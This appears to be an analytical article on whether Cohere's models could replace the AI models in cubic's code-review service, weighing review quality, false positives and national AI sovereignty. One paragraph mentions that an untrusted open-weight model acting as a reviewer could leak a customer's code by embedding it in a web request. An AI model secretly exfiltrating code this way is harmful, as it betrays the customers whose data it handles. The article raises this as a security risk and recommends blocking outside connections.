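The model could fit on a single data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, leaving some room for the code it reads. With compression, it could fit on a smaller chip. A ministry could afford one such chip much more easily than the hardware for a very large model.

Cohere also makes Command A+, a general-purpose model designed for critical infrastructure. Cohere says it published the model under the Apache 2.0 licence, so customers may run and modify it without asking permission. Command A+ works in 48 languages, which could help German or Japanese programmers who want comments in their own language, although language coverage isn't a measure of how many bugs it would find.

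Cohere describes North Mini Code's performance as strong, but there appear to be no public scores for it or Command A+ as code reviewers. Tests of other models give only a rough idea of how much changing models could hurt review quality. In Martian's two experiments, the choice of model changed recall by up to 15 percentage points in a simple review system and not at all in a more elaborate one.

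In March, cubic found about 94 of the 136 known problems in Martian's offline test. It would find about 74 if a change of model reduced its recall by 15 percentage points, but the number might barely fall if cubic's own software made up for the weaker model. These figures are only illustrative, because Martian's two experiments didn't include a Cohere model, and Cohere's models could do worse than any of the models tested.

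False positives could be a bigger problem than missed bugs, at least at first. Filtering comments by confidence works only if the model assigns low confidence to comments that are likely to be wrong, and the founders chose Claude Sonnet 4 partly for this ability. If a replacement model assigned high confidence to every comment, cubic would post more bad comments until the team adjusted its filters.

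North Mini Code may also be better suited to cubic's auto-fix than to finding bugs. Cohere built the model for coding agents, which search through files, edit them and run tests, as auto-fix does. A team's tests can also catch some of auto-fix's mistakes. Finding a bug that nobody has pointed out is a different skill, and tests help less with it because a model that misses the bug produces nothing to test.

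Cohere's search models could be useful even if its coding model isn't good enough. A model like Rerank, which had reached its fifth version by November, might help cubic choose which files to read alongside a diff. This is speculation, since Cohere hasn't described such a plan. A model that ranks business documents well may also do worse with code.

The safest plan for Cohere would be to keep outside models in the hosted product and offer its own models in private installations. cubic already uses different models for different parts of a review, so its software should be able to switch suppliers. But banks and ministries, which have the most to lose from a missed vulnerability, might get the weaker reviewer. Cohere could check this fairly cheaply by running both versions on Martian's 50 public pull requests. Publishing the results would let customers decide whether the extra privacy was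 worth any loss in review quality.

The ministry could also use another company's open-weight model, whose parameters are published so that others can run it. Cohere's *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model* warns that untrusted models of this kind may leak data even when customers host them. In principle, a reviewing agent with internet access could include a piece of code in a web request. Cohere has an interest in making this argument, since it sells an alternative. The risk is much smaller on an air-gapped network, where the request couldn't reach an outside server. Blocking the reviewer's outside connections is a sensible precaution with any model, including Cohere's.

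### Can Cohere offer sovereignty with foreign money and chips?

If Cohere replaced OpenAI and Anthropic, cubic's customers would depend on Cohere, which depends on foreign companies. Whether this dependence matters depends on how sovereignty is defined.

*Cohere's European push highlights the rise of AI's middle powers* (Goldman, 2026) describes countries such as Canada, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea trying to build alternatives to American and Chinese AI. For that goal, a supplier's owners and equipment matter as well as its products. Cohere defines sovereignty by the customer's control, so a ministry could fully meet its definition by running Command A+ on its own servers, even if American companies supplied every chip in them.

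Cohere's investors are the easiest target for sceptics, but they are more likely to influence what Cohere builds next or whom it sells to than to see its customers' data. A small stake doesn't normally give an investor access to that data, and it certainly doesn't let one read code on a ministry's server. The American companies AMD, Nvidia and Salesforce joined Cohere's $500 million funding round in August 2025, which two Canadian firms, Radical Ventures and Inovia Capital, led. Another investor, Prosperity7 Ventures, belongs to the Saudi oil company Aramco.

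Chips create a stronger dependence on the United States. Cohere's customers can run North and the Command A models on AMD's Instinct chips instead of Nvidia's. AMD promotes these chips for sovereign AI projects in Canada and elsewhere, but both companies are American. If the United States restricted exports, a ministry could keep using the chips it already owned but might not be able to replace them or buy more. Very few countries could avoid this problem, so a definition of sovereignty that required domestic chips would rule out almost every supplier.

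Data centres are the part Cohere and its customers can control most easily. Particle.news' *Bell and Cohere Launch Sovereign AI Platform on Canadian Data Centres* reports that Bell hosts Cohere's models and North in six Canadian data centres so that data and infrastructure stay in the country. It also reports that C$240 million in federal support will give Cohere computing power at an Ontario data centre owned by CoreWeave, an American company. The US CLOUD Act lets American authorities require American companies to hand over data they control, even if they store it abroad, so a data centre's location alone doesn't determine which government can demand its data.

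This would matter much more if cubic ran its reviews on CoreWeave's machines than if Cohere only trained models there, because training doesn't require a customer's code to be on them. Before signing a contract for a "sovereign" version of cubic, a ministry should ask who operates the machines that would process its code.

Governments and investors have endorsed Cohere's claim, but they aren't neutral. The Government of Canada's *Canada partners with Cohere to accelerate world-leading artificial intelligence* (2025) presents the government's work with the company as a way to protect the country's digital sovereignty. Canada had already agreed to support Cohere financially and has since become a shareholder. Schwarz Digits' *Cohere and Aleph Alpha to Form Global AI Powerhouse* (2026) describes the two companies as trusted suppliers of sovereign AI and also announces Schwarz Group's own investment.

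A better test of sovereignty than the label is what would stop working if a foreign government ordered a supplier to cut off a customer. A ministry running Command A+ on its own servers could keep using it, because the licence lets it keep the model and the model doesn't need to contact Cohere. The ministry would miss out on future versions, which would matter more over time. With cubic as it worked in October, an order to its model providers could stop AI reviews the same day, unless cubic found other models to use.
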